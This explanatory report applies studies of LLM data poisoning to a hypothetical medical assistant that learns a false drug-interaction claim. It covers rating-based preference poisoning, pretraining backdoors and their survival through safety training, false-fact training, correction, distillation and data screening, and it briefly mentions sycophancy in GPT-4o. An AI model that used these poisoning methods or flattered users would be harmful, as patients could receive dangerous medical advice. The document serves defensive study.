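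The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to state a false claim in some replies and a correct one in others, then rewards the false replies. The attack needs this mix because the attacker must have false replies to reward, and training has little to change if every reply is already false. GPT-5, which is far more capable than the models in the main experiments, also produced the false claim in response to such prompts, in 43% of 150 test replies. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the results.

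They mainly used a preference-tuning method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, or KTO, which needs only single ratings and no pairs of answers. The loss for one rated reply is

$$L = 1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big), \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, and $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down. The model being tuned assigns the reply probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a fixed copy from before tuning assigns it $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so $g_\theta$ measures how much more likely the reply has become. $z_0(x)$ measures how far the model has drifted overall from that copy on the same prompt, $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

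Suppose tuning raises a reply's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Then $g_\theta = \log 1.6$, or about 0.47. If we leave out $z_0$, the loss falls from 0.500 to 0.488 if the user rated the reply up, and rises to 0.512 if the user rated it down. Training therefore makes replies that users rated up more likely and those they rated down less likely, whether or not the replies are true.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and trained a LoRA adapter on 2,000 ratings. The attacker supplied 200 of these and a public preference dataset supplied the rest. In one version, the false claims described invented animals, such as a "wag" that lives in the African jungle. Other versions used false financial news and a security flaw in computer code. Hillel and colleagues then questioned the tuned model as any other user might, without the attacker's prompts:

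| False content | Type of question | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Choice of two statements | 5% | 51–65% |
| Financial news | Choice of two statements | 34% | 81% |
| Insecure code | Choice of two programs | Not stated | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open request | Not stated | 60% |
| Invented animals, financial news | Open question | Not stated | Almost no effect |

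The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

The last row of the table shows the most important limit on the result. In the two-option test, the question contains the false claim, and the model only has to choose it. When Hillel and colleagues instead asked an open question about what a wag was, the model answered from what it had learned in pretraining, even with 2,000 poisoned ratings among 5,000. They got false answers to 16% of open questions only after poisoning 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, which no single patient could do unnoticed.

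None of the experiments included a medical claim, so it's hard to tell which result applies to a drug interaction. "Can I take both?" is an open question, but the answer is yes or no, so it resembles the two-option test more than "What is a wag?" does. Hillel and colleagues also suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write, such as insecure code, than to teach it a new concept, and a model can already write a reassuring answer about two familiar drugs. On the other hand, the model has already been trained on correct warnings about these drugs, whereas it had no earlier training on wags.

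Preference tuning can teach facts. Hillel and colleagues put the ordinary question and the false answer directly into the training data, as someone with access to Larkfield's files could. The model then chose the false statement 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open answers. The attack through ratings is weaker because what the model learns from the attacker's odd prompts has to carry over to ordinary questions.

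Other users' ratings did little to dilute the attack. In the experiment on financial news, 100 poisoned ratings had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when those 100 were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the ordinary ratings didn't counteract the poisoned ones because they concerned other subjects. That would match the earlier argument about the share of relevant text. No other simulated user rated answers about the false news, whereas some of Larkfield's patients might well give a thumbs-up to a correct warning about clarithromycin. The experiment doesn't show how many such ratings it would take to cancel the attack.

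The attack's effect also depended on the tuning method. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on invented animals with direct preference optimisation, using the same prompts and false answers. They call the effect comparable, but report 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for open ones. It isn't clear whether the 11% is the rate or the increase, but either way it is far below 51%. Larkfield's choice between two standard methods could therefore matter more than how many honest ratings it collects.

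A script simulated all of the feedback, assembling the training set and assigning every rating. The experiment therefore left out any steps a company might take between receiving a rating and training on it, such as limiting how many ratings it accepts from one account. The attacker also supplied a tenth of all ratings in the main experiments. At Larkfield, one patient who submitted 200 of 2,000 ratings would stand out, and an engineer who opened any of those conversations would see that the prompts were strange. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have more trouble spotting 200 ratings, but it might also use only a small sample of the ratings it receives.

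### False statements in clinical notes

A false statement can enter a clinical note without any attacker, for example from a faulty template. If the assistant repeats it in a summary and a doctor signs the summary, Larkfield will train on the statement as though a doctor had written it. How often this happens depends partly on how well a model detects false statements in its input.

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether language models accepted or flagged false medical statements. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where several of the researchers work, they used three kinds of text: real discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding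 from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, an article for the technology site heise, reports that the study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's summary gives nine models and over a million prompts, and does not explain the difference. With neutral wording, the models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those in Reddit posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports an average of about 32% across all three kinds of text.

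These percentages describe how the models responded to prompts. Omar and colleagues did not train the models on the false notes, so the study is not evidence that a false clinical note does five times as much damage in training as a false Reddit post. The study still matters for the update loop because an assistant that accepts an error in a note can copy it into new text, which can then enter the training data.

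The gap between 46% and 9% can't isolate the effect of clinical wording, because physicians invented the recommendations in the discharge notes, while the Reddit posts contained myths already in circulation. A model's training data probably includes many pages that debunk a popular myth and none about a recommendation that someone has just made up, which may explain some of the gap. The gap is often attributed to writing style alone. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, for example, describes the researchers as presenting "the exact same claim" in casual and then in clinical language.

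The study's other tests are better evidence that wording matters, because they changed only how the question presented a claim. Models accepted more false statements when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. The share they accepted fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt added that many people supported the statement. Live Science reports that the reference to a senior clinician made models more sceptical, but Dennstädt and Reuters report the opposite. If those two are right, a doctor's signature on a false note could make a later model less likely to question it.

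GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, accepted more than 60%. Some models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Newer models may do better than any of these, but Larkfield can't assume that its assistant would, since it is also an open model with extra medical training.

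### A small model of the update loop

A simple calculation helps show whether a false claim would spread or die out once it is in the loop. Suppose a share $e_t$ of the assistant's answers to one question are false after update $t$. Larkfield then collects new training text on that question. The assistant wrote a share $\lambda$ of this text, and people wrote the rest. Everything people wrote is true. Doctors correct a share $r$ of the assistant's false answers before training.

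If the engineers retrain the clean open model on the new text, and the new version gives the false answer as often as the text does, then

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda(1-r)\,e_t$$

If $e_0 = 0.20$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $r = 0.3$, each update multiplies the false share by $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so it falls from 0.20 to 0.084 and then to 0.035. All values in this calculation are illustrative and don't come from any real company.

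If the engineers instead start from the previous version's weights, the new version keeps some of what the old one did. Let $k$ be the share of the old behaviour that each update keeps:

$$e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + (1-k)\,\lambda(1-r)\,e_t$$

With $k = 0.8$, each update multiplies the false share by 0.884, so it falls only to 0.177 and then to 0.156. Halving it takes between five and six updates. If updates come every three months, patients could still be reading the false answer at half its original rate almost a year and a half later. Experiments on later training can measure how much of its old behaviour a real model keeps.

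The error does not grow in either case. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, because $\lambda$, $r$ and $k$ all lie between 0 and 1. Even if the assistant wrote all of the new text and nobody corrected it, its false answers would stay at 20%. Copying the assistant's output can preserve an error, but the error becomes more common only if the process favours the false answer or somebody adds more false text.

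Selection can happen without an attacker. If Larkfield trained only on replies that patients rated highly, and patients preferred "Yes, you can take both" to "Stop and call your doctor", the training data would favor the first kind of reply. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of a real fault linked to learning from users' feedback, sycophancy in GPT-4o, which tended to flatter users and agree with them.

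Let $s$ be the number of times more likely an uncorrected false answer is than a correct one to get into the training set. If the assistant's text still makes up a share $\lambda$ of the total, retraining from the clean model gives

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda\,\frac{s(1-r)\,e_t}{1 + (s-1)(1-r)\,e_t}$$

With $s = 1$, this is the original formula. A rare error grows only if $s$ is greater than $1/[\lambda(1-r)]$, which is about 2.4 with the values above, so a mild preference for reassuring answers would slow the decline but not reverse it. With $s = 4$, the false share rises from 20% to 24% after one update and levels off at about 32%, because the true text written by people limits it.

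Fresh poison has a different effect. Suppose that an attacker, or a template that nobody has repaired, makes a further share $\varphi$ of the new text false at every update. This replaces some of the true text that people would have written:

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda(1-r)\,e_t + \varphi$$

The false answer's share moves towards $\varphi/[1-\lambda(1-r)]$, however common it was at the start. If $\varphi = 0.02$, the loop turns a steady 2% of false text into about 3.4% of false answers.

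| Scenario (all values illustrative) | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the clean model | 20% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Each update keeps 80% of the old behaviour | 20% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Clean model, false answers 4 times as likely to be selected | 20% | 23.7% | 26.6% | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| Clean model, 2% fresh poison at every update | 20% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% |

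In the last two scenarios, starting from the old weights would slow the changes but lead to the same final percentages. Keeping old behaviour therefore makes an error last longer, but whether the error keeps being renewed depends on selection and fresh poison.

*LLM Hypnosis* suggests that deliberate selection can be strong. One round of tuning with 200 poisoned ratings raised the rate at which the model chose a false statement from 5% to at least 51%. This increase doesn't measure $s$, because preference tuning directly raises the probability of the preferred answer and doesn't simply match its share in the data. The attacker also chose every prompt and rating. To estimate $s$ for ordinary patients, Larkfield could compare how often they gave a thumbs-up to answers its doctors have marked as true and to those marked as false.

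The correction rate $r$ is just as uncertain, because a draft that a doctor signed unread looks the same in the training data as one the doctor checked carefully. Asking the assistant to check its own notes would probably catch few of these errors, because the check would use the same weights that produced them.

Software that always picks the most probable answer also selects which false answers return. A false answer with a probability of 20% can't return through the assistant's writing, but one with a probability above 50% returns every time. If the assistant writes 90% of the new text on the question and doctors correct 30% of its errors, 63% of that text will be false. A version retrained on it would again give the false answer every time, even though it started from the clean model. This could happen with an obscure drug, where few people write anything that contradicts the assistant.

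### Which companies train on health conversations and ratings

Larkfield chooses its own training data. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use a general product, and whether their conversations can be used to update the model depends on the company's policy.

OpenAI may train on conversations with the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* relies on this combination of conversation and rating. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what business customers or API users enter or receive, though they can choose to share data.

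OpenAI's statements about Health in ChatGPT, where users can connect their medical records, have changed or conflict. In January 2026, OpenAI promised not to use conversations in Health to train its foundation models. In June, it said in its *Health Privacy Notice* that it would not do so by default, and that a limited number of staff and contractors might see the data to improve safety unless the user had opted out. In July, it said it would not train on connected records or on conversations that use them, whatever setting the user chose.

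OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* contradicts the July announcement. According to the help page, OpenAI still does not train on the connected records themselves, but the user's ordinary setting determines whether it can train on conversations that refer to them. The help page seems to be more recent, since it covers Android and desktop apps and the July launch was for the web and iPhones. Neither page mentions ratings, so it is also unclear whether a thumbs-up in one of these conversations would let OpenAI train on it.

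The exclusion may have covered only a minority of health conversations. OpenAI found that early users with access to a separate health space in ChatGPT held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside it. Under the July rules, conversations that don't use connected records follow the user's ordinary setting.

Anthropic may train on conversations with the consumer versions of its chatbot Claude if the user allows it. It then keeps the data for five years, and it keeps ratings and other feedback for the same period. If the user doesn't agree, Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days. It doesn't use deleted conversations for future training. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's terms, describes an exception to the opt-out for rated conversations, similar to OpenAI's. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Adds Features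 for Doctors, Patients in Health Care Push* reports that Anthropic promised not to train on "health care user data", though it's unclear whether this covers a medical question in an ordinary Claude conversation.

| Data | May the company train on it? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including medical ones | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT conversations that the user rated | Yes, even after an opt-out |
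| Medical records connected to ChatGPT | No |
| ChatGPT conversations that use those records | No (July announcement), or depending on the user's setting (help page) |
| OpenAI's business products and programming interface | Not by default |
| Consumer Claude conversations | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Anthropic's health care user data | No, according to Bloomberg |

These policies set out what the companies may do, which can be much more than they actually do. A hospital's note-writing software may also have completely different terms from a public chatbot's.

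Excluding medical records from training protects patients' privacy and blocks one way errors in those records could return. It does much less to stop a deliberate attack through ratings, because an attacker can ask about two drugs in an ordinary conversation, leave training switched on and rate the answer without connecting any records.

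## Whether false content survives later training and correction

Suppose that Larkfield's assistant has learned the false claim that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together, and that the next update contains nothing false. The calculation for the update loop assumed that each update keeps 80% of the old behaviour, but in experiments later training has left some planted behaviour almost intact and removed other behaviour almost completely. The result depends heavily on whether the new data state the correct claim or only leave out the false one. A model that again answers correctly when asked directly about the two drugs may still make mistakes when it has to apply that fact, for example when reviewing a patient's medication list.

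### Pretraining poison after fine-tuning and preference tuning

Every assistant goes through further training after pretraining, so poison from the web can affect a patient only if its effects survive that training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with a poison share of 0.1%. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation with clean data, and compared the results with unpoisoned models.

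| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After fine-tuning and preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Persisted, most clearly in the larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent effect |
| Favouring a false fact or a particular product | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

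The gibberish attack persisted even at a poison share of 0.001%.

The last row is the closest to medical misinformation that needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 false factual comparisons and 50 product preferences. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one of their models answered no and gave made-up areas for both states as support. The researchers counted a success whenever the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, which doesn't show how often it would write the false answer.

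There was also a lot of poison for each claim. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, so even if the researchers spread it over all 100 comparisons, each got about a million. Alber and colleagues used that much for all their vaccine misinformation, and it is probably far more than the rest of the corpus contained on most of these comparisons. The poison was also written as chats between a user and an assistant, so it was closer to the way a chat model is used than a false journal article would be.

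One likely reason the attack on harmful requests failed is that the fine-tuning data included safe answers to such requests, which trained the models directly against it. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer because they had trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for this design. With the trigger present, the models often produced disjointed text instead. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors fine-tuned into a model could survive safety training, and that they persisted more in larger models. The attack's failure in small models is therefore weak evidence that safety training would remove a backdoor from a large one.

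### How clean training wears down a backdoor

Souly and colleagues measured how quickly a backdoor fades when training continues on clean text. They gave Pythia five poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, which taught it to switch to German after the trigger, and then trained it on about 1,000 clean batches, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 10 to 100 batches lowers it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

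Just after the poisoning, some phrases that resembled the trigger also activated the backdoor, but clean training soon stopped this. A short period of clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find by accident without removing it.

The slow decline fits the earlier account of backdoors, in which clean text disturbs the trigger's effect only indirectly, through shared weights. The rate of decline also depended on how the researchers had mixed poisoned and clean batches, even when all the mixtures had started with nearly perfect attack success. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about why.

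Clean fine-tuning had a larger effect. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 harmless questions and answers, the attack success rate fell almost to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. None of these questions was a harmful request, so the clean data nearly eliminated the backdoor without contradicting it.

General forgetting may be part of the explanation. In another of their runs, fine-tuning on just 1,000 unpoisoned examples cut the model's accuracy on easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model no longer answered in the expected format. Larkfield would also need ten times its fine-tuning set to reach 100,000 clean examples.

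Souly and colleagues needed far fewer examples when they trained against the planted behaviour itself. Training on 100 German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and training on 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but would have to know what the backdoor makes the model do. Souly and colleagues describe this as simulated alignment and say they have not assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic training.

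### True and false text in the same update

An update can also bring both the correct fact and a false version of it, for instance when Larkfield collects new web pages about a drug. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They varied the share of statements that were false:

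| False share of the statements | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

Typically another 25–35% of answers were ambiguous. Of the rest, roughly 7–14% were false when the false share was 10%, and 36–51% when it was 50%. This is close to the earlier formula, in which the probability of a false answer approaches the false share of the text on that question. It suggests that correct text in the same update limits the damage. However, the training corpus contained only these facts, so it was much more concentrated than any real update.

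The models' preferred answers stayed stable for long stretches of training and then flipped within a short time. Larkfield's assistant could therefore train on some false text in one update and still pass its tests, then give the false answer after training on a similar amount in the next update.

Early in training, models could also generate arguments for the false answer. For example, one model's justification for a wrong atomic number for helium was that helium has four protons. After more training, the false answer remained, but the explanations became repetitive.

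Churina and colleagues copied internal activity from a clean model into a poisoned one at selected layers, which restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked less well when the poisoned model strongly preferred the false answer. Because the copied activity came from a clean model, the result doesn't show that the poisoned model still stored the correct answer. A developer who had the clean model could also use it instead of repairing the poisoned one. Training ended with the poisoned mixture, so the experiment didn't test whether later training on clean text would reverse the change.

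### Separating the false claim from the training

Any further training can damage a model, whether or not the new text is true. To isolate the effect of the falsehood, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models in pairs. For example, they trained one model on a sentence saying that the capital of France is Berlin, and its control on the same sentence with Paris instead. The sentence appeared at the same place in both datasets, with the same number of repetitions and the same training schedule. Only a difference in damage between the two models can therefore come from the false statement.

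Their experiment with a false anatomical claim shows why the control is necessary. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with nine billion weights, on 1,800 documents that placed the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The control read 1,800 documents with the correct position, and even the words "left" and "right" appeared equally often in both sets. The researchers then used MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions:

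| Version of the model | Score on MMLU | Correct anatomy answers, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 106 |
| After training on the correct position | 69.6% | 84 |
| After training on the false position | 69.3% | 85 |

The poisoned model lost 8.0 points, 0.2 more than its control. The 95% interval for that difference ran from 0.5 points worse than the control to 0.1 points better, so the false claim may have had no effect on the score. Two more pairs with different random seeds gave similar results.

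Yet the poisoned model favoured the wrong position on all 12 test questions about where the spleen is. The MMLU score did not reveal this because only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and the model still answered the two about its position correctly. If Larkfield compared exam scores before and after such an update, it would see that the training had gone badly, but it could not tell from the scores that the data contained a false claim.

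### From a false answer to a wrong decision

To test whether a false fact affects decisions, Tian and Rizoiu designed a guessing game that never appears in the training data. A simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. It sends the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and applies a fixed rule to the answers to choose a card, so its choices can change only if the model's answers change.

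Each card $a$ has a code of seven ones and zeros, $w(a)$, in which $w_j(a)$ is 1 if question $j$ names that city. If $b_j$ is the model's answer to question $j$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the program picks the card with the smallest distance

$$d(b,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{7}\lvert b_j-w_j(a)\rvert$$

The codes of any two cards differ in exactly four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the choice. Berlin beats Paris only if at least three of the four answers that distinguish them are wrong, or two if the tie-break favors Berlin.

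Eleven countries received 1,000 false statements each in the main experiment, which used eight models. On direct questions, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, they chose it far less often:

| Model | False choices on direct questions | False choices in the game, control → poisoned | Correct choices in the game, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
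| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

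False choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. The program's error correction explains part of this. Suppose that each of the four distinguishing answers is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. Ignoring ties and the other six cards, the false capital wins with probability

$$P = 4p^3(1-p)+p^4$$

In the smallest model, 42.4% of these answers favoured the false capital after poisoning. The formula then gives 21%, close to the observed 21.3%. It fits the next larger model less well, giving about 3% compared with the observed 5.6%.

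The false fact had already lost much of its influence when the question took a different form, and combining seven answers reduced that influence further. A decision based on one answer lacks the protection of combining several. Deciding whether to dispense clarithromycin to a patient on simvastatin may be closer to answering the single question than to playing the game.

The poisoned models also made errors other than the planted one. Gemma's choices of the false capital rose by 10.3 points, while its choices of the true capital fell by 26.4. The second change was larger because a mixture of answers, some consistent with the true capital and some with the false one, can point to a third city.

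A model could also answer the direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. The false statements had made the model less sure of the true capital without reversing its preference.

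In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over allegedly deliberate fires. As training went on, the number of replies giving 183 as the number of people charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But the model often gave other numbers that were far too high instead, and wrong decisions under fixed thresholds rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

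Models trained on neutral text made 68 such errors, so the false posts were not the only cause. The posts also stayed in the data throughout, so the experiment did not test training on clean data. But the result suggests that if Larkfield searched its assistant's answers for a specific wrong dose, it could miss a model that no longer gave that exact figure and still recommended far too much.

### Leaving out the falsehood and stating the truth

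After poisoning the model, Tian and Rizoiu continued training it in two ways, with equal amounts of text. Replay used new text that did not mention the affected countries, while truthful correction used new text that included their real capitals. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for the main comparison and repeated each condition three times.

Replay did not help, as completions that started with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In direct comparisons, the model ranked the true capital higher in 14 of 165 cases after replay and in 163 after correction. Single runs with Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B showed the same pattern. After general text, they still produced 11 and 12 of the 12 false capitals, respectively, and after correction they produced none. The correction also lasted through a further 512,000 tokens that didn't mention the countries.

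Souly and colleagues, by contrast, saw a backdoor disappear after enough training on unrelated examples. The experiments also differed in their models, amount of training and planted behaviour, so they do not show that false facts generally outlast backdoors. For Larkfield, an update that merely omits the false claim may leave it in the model.

When the false statements had completely replaced the true ones in the earlier training, the models made mostly wrong decisions even after correction. After 2,048 correction steps, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they chose correctly in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Clean models that received the same correction chose correctly in 88.4% of games.

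To separate the effect of correction from that of extra training, the researchers calculated a difference between two differences:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{poisoned}} - d_{\text{clean}}$$

Each $d$ is the percentage of correct choices in the game after correction minus the percentage after replay, for models that started poisoned or clean. A negative value means that correction harmed the poisoned models more than the clean ones, relative to replay. The values for the three runs were −67, −27 and −72 percentage points.

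In Tian and Rizoiu's summary, correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. Their detailed figures suggest something slightly different. The poisoned models chose correctly in 81–94% of games before the correction, so most of the decisions survived the poisoning and went wrong during the correction.

The false capitals weren't the main problem afterwards either, since the corrected models chose them on only 25 of 825 boards. The models said yes about half the time, whether the right answer was yes or no. They did poorly even on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, where believing the falsehood wouldn't change the answer. They seem to have lost the ability to use these facts in this kind of question, which is a different fault from retaining a hidden false belief.

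Results were much better when the earlier training had included true statements alongside the false ones. Correct choices in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction, and some of the clean models also made fewer correct choices. Some effect of the poisoning remained, since the corrected models preferred the true capital by a smaller margin than the clean models. When told to assume the false capital, the corrected models chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models.

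The evidence for the severe failure comes from one small model and three runs. Llama and Gemma also made worse decisions after correction, but their clean controls did too, so the decline can't be attributed to poisoning.

### What this means for clinical advice

Several of these findings probably apply to medical facts, because they concern how training works rather than geography. Larkfield will probably have to state the correct interaction explicitly, preferably in different forms, such as labels, patients' questions and medication reviews. It should then test whether the assistant uses the fact, for example by giving it a list of eight drugs and asking which ones to stop. Comparing the assistant with a second model that had the same training without the false claim would show how much of any decline came from the update itself.

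Larkfield's situation is probably closer to the milder of the two correction experiments, because its data would normally still contain correct drug labels alongside the false text. A dataset in which every statement about an interaction is false would be unusual except in a deliberately poisoned model.

The numbers themselves are unlikely to transfer to clinical models. False statements made up about 35% of the training tokens for the two smallest models in the capital game, and a question about a capital city has one short correct answer. Advice about taking two drugs together may depend on the dose, the patient's kidneys and whether one drug can wait until the other course is finished. Tian and Rizoiu's only medical subject was the spleen, and they report no attempt to correct the claim about it afterwards. None of these experiments followed a false treatment recommendation through a series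 of realistic updates or had doctors judge the resulting advice.

A patient may dispute a false answer by saying that her pharmacist told her otherwise, so it would also help to know how the assistant responds. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested implanted claims by challenging the model and by giving it downstream tasks, and Larkfield could do the same for drug interactions.

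### Copying answers into a successor, or starting again

A false claim can survive even when developers replace the model. They often train a new model on an old one's answers because this is a cheap way to produce thousands of examples. Suppose Larkfield has its poisoned assistant answer 20,000 questions to train its replacement. If 40 of the questions ask about taking simvastatin with clarithromycin, and half of those answers are false, the new training set contains 20 false examples about this combination, even if Larkfield has already deleted the poisoned document.

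Some developers copy the old model's probabilities as well as its words. For each token, the loss is

$$L_{\text{copy}}=-\sum_j p_j^{\text{old}}\log p_j^{\text{new}}$$

where $p_j^{\text{old}}$ and $p_j^{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the old and new models give to token $j$. This loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The new model can therefore learn a false answer to which the old one gives a probability of 20%, even if the old one never writes it because its software always picks the most probable answer.

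A backdoor is less likely to pass to the new model in this way. If none of the 20,000 questions contains the trigger, the old model's answers give the new one no direct examples of the planted behaviour. This protection would be lost if the trigger were a common brand name, which the questions would probably contain. Even without direct examples, the new model may not be completely safe, because training on one subject can change behaviour on others, as the work on emergent misalignment showed. These are deductions from how training works, and how much false medical content passes from one model to another would have to be measured.

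Retraining from a clean base model removes the false claim only if the claim is also gone from the training data. Larkfield would have to remove the original false document, the drafts that doctors signed without noticing the error, notes that repeat it, ratings that rewarded it, and examples that the poisoned assistant generated. Deleting a LoRA adapter removes what it learned, but a new adapter trained on the uncleaned dataset will learn the claim again. If the claim was already in the open model that Larkfield downloaded, the company needs a different base model.

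Larkfield also has to decide how far back to go. The last version from before the false text entered the training data is a safer starting point than the last version that answered correctly, which may already be affected. A model's preference can flip suddenly from the true answer to the false one after a long stable period, and a model can answer a direct question correctly even after false text has made it less reliable on that fact. Larkfield can identify the safer version only if it has kept the weights of each version and a record of the data that went into it.

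## Screening data before training

Suppose Larkfield has collected 100,000 fine-tuning examples for its next update, and 250 of them contain the false claim that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe to take together. Removing these examples before training is much easier than correcting the model afterwards, but they are hard to find because they make up only 0.25% of the batch and read like the correct ones. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) points out that poisoning without an explicit trigger is hard to detect partly because nobody knows in advance which task or false content to look for. Larkfield can run several checks on the batch, but most don't test whether a statement is true.

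### Recorded origin and file integrity

The engineers start with provenance, a record of who wrote each example, where the company got it and who changed it later. They also compute a checksum, or hash, of each file. The person responsible signs the hash digitally, so nobody else can replace both the file and its hash without being noticed.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping these records in a signed database that accepts only additions. It also recommends verifying the data again whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, which for Larkfield means at every update.

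These checks catch examples with no known source and files that someone altered after signing. They miss a false answer from a contractor who was entitled to submit it, because that answer has a valid signature. Content credentials, a form of signed provenance data, have a similar limit. According to the NSA guidance, they can't show whether content is true. The guidance also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data, but such a certification can't cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

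Provenance records are most useful after another check has found a problem. If a doctor spots one false answer about the two drugs and the record shows which contractor wrote it, the engineers can set aside all of that contractor's examples, including false ones nobody has noticed.

### Duplicates

Developers routinely remove duplicates when they prepare text for pretraining, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data Security in Large Language Models*. Larkfield can do the same with its fine-tuning examples. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near copies, the software can split each text into overlapping runs of five words and compare the two sets of runs, $A$ and $B$:

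$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$J$ is the share of all the runs in the two texts that appear in both. If $J$ is above a chosen limit, such as 0.8, the software deletes one of the texts.

Deduplication works well against a faulty note template if the software compares single sentences as well as whole notes, because it then reduces a thousand copies of one wrong sentence to one. It does little against 250 false answers if a language model has worded each one differently, and Alber and colleagues' attack showed that such text is cheap to generate.

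Removing duplicates can make an untriggered attack stronger. Suppose the batch also contains 300 copies of a standard warning against the combination. The 250 false answers then make up 45% of the 550 examples on the subject. If the software reduces the 300 warnings to one but keeps all the false answers, the false share rises to more than 99%. Larkfield should check how much correct text remains on each high-risk subject after removing duplicates.

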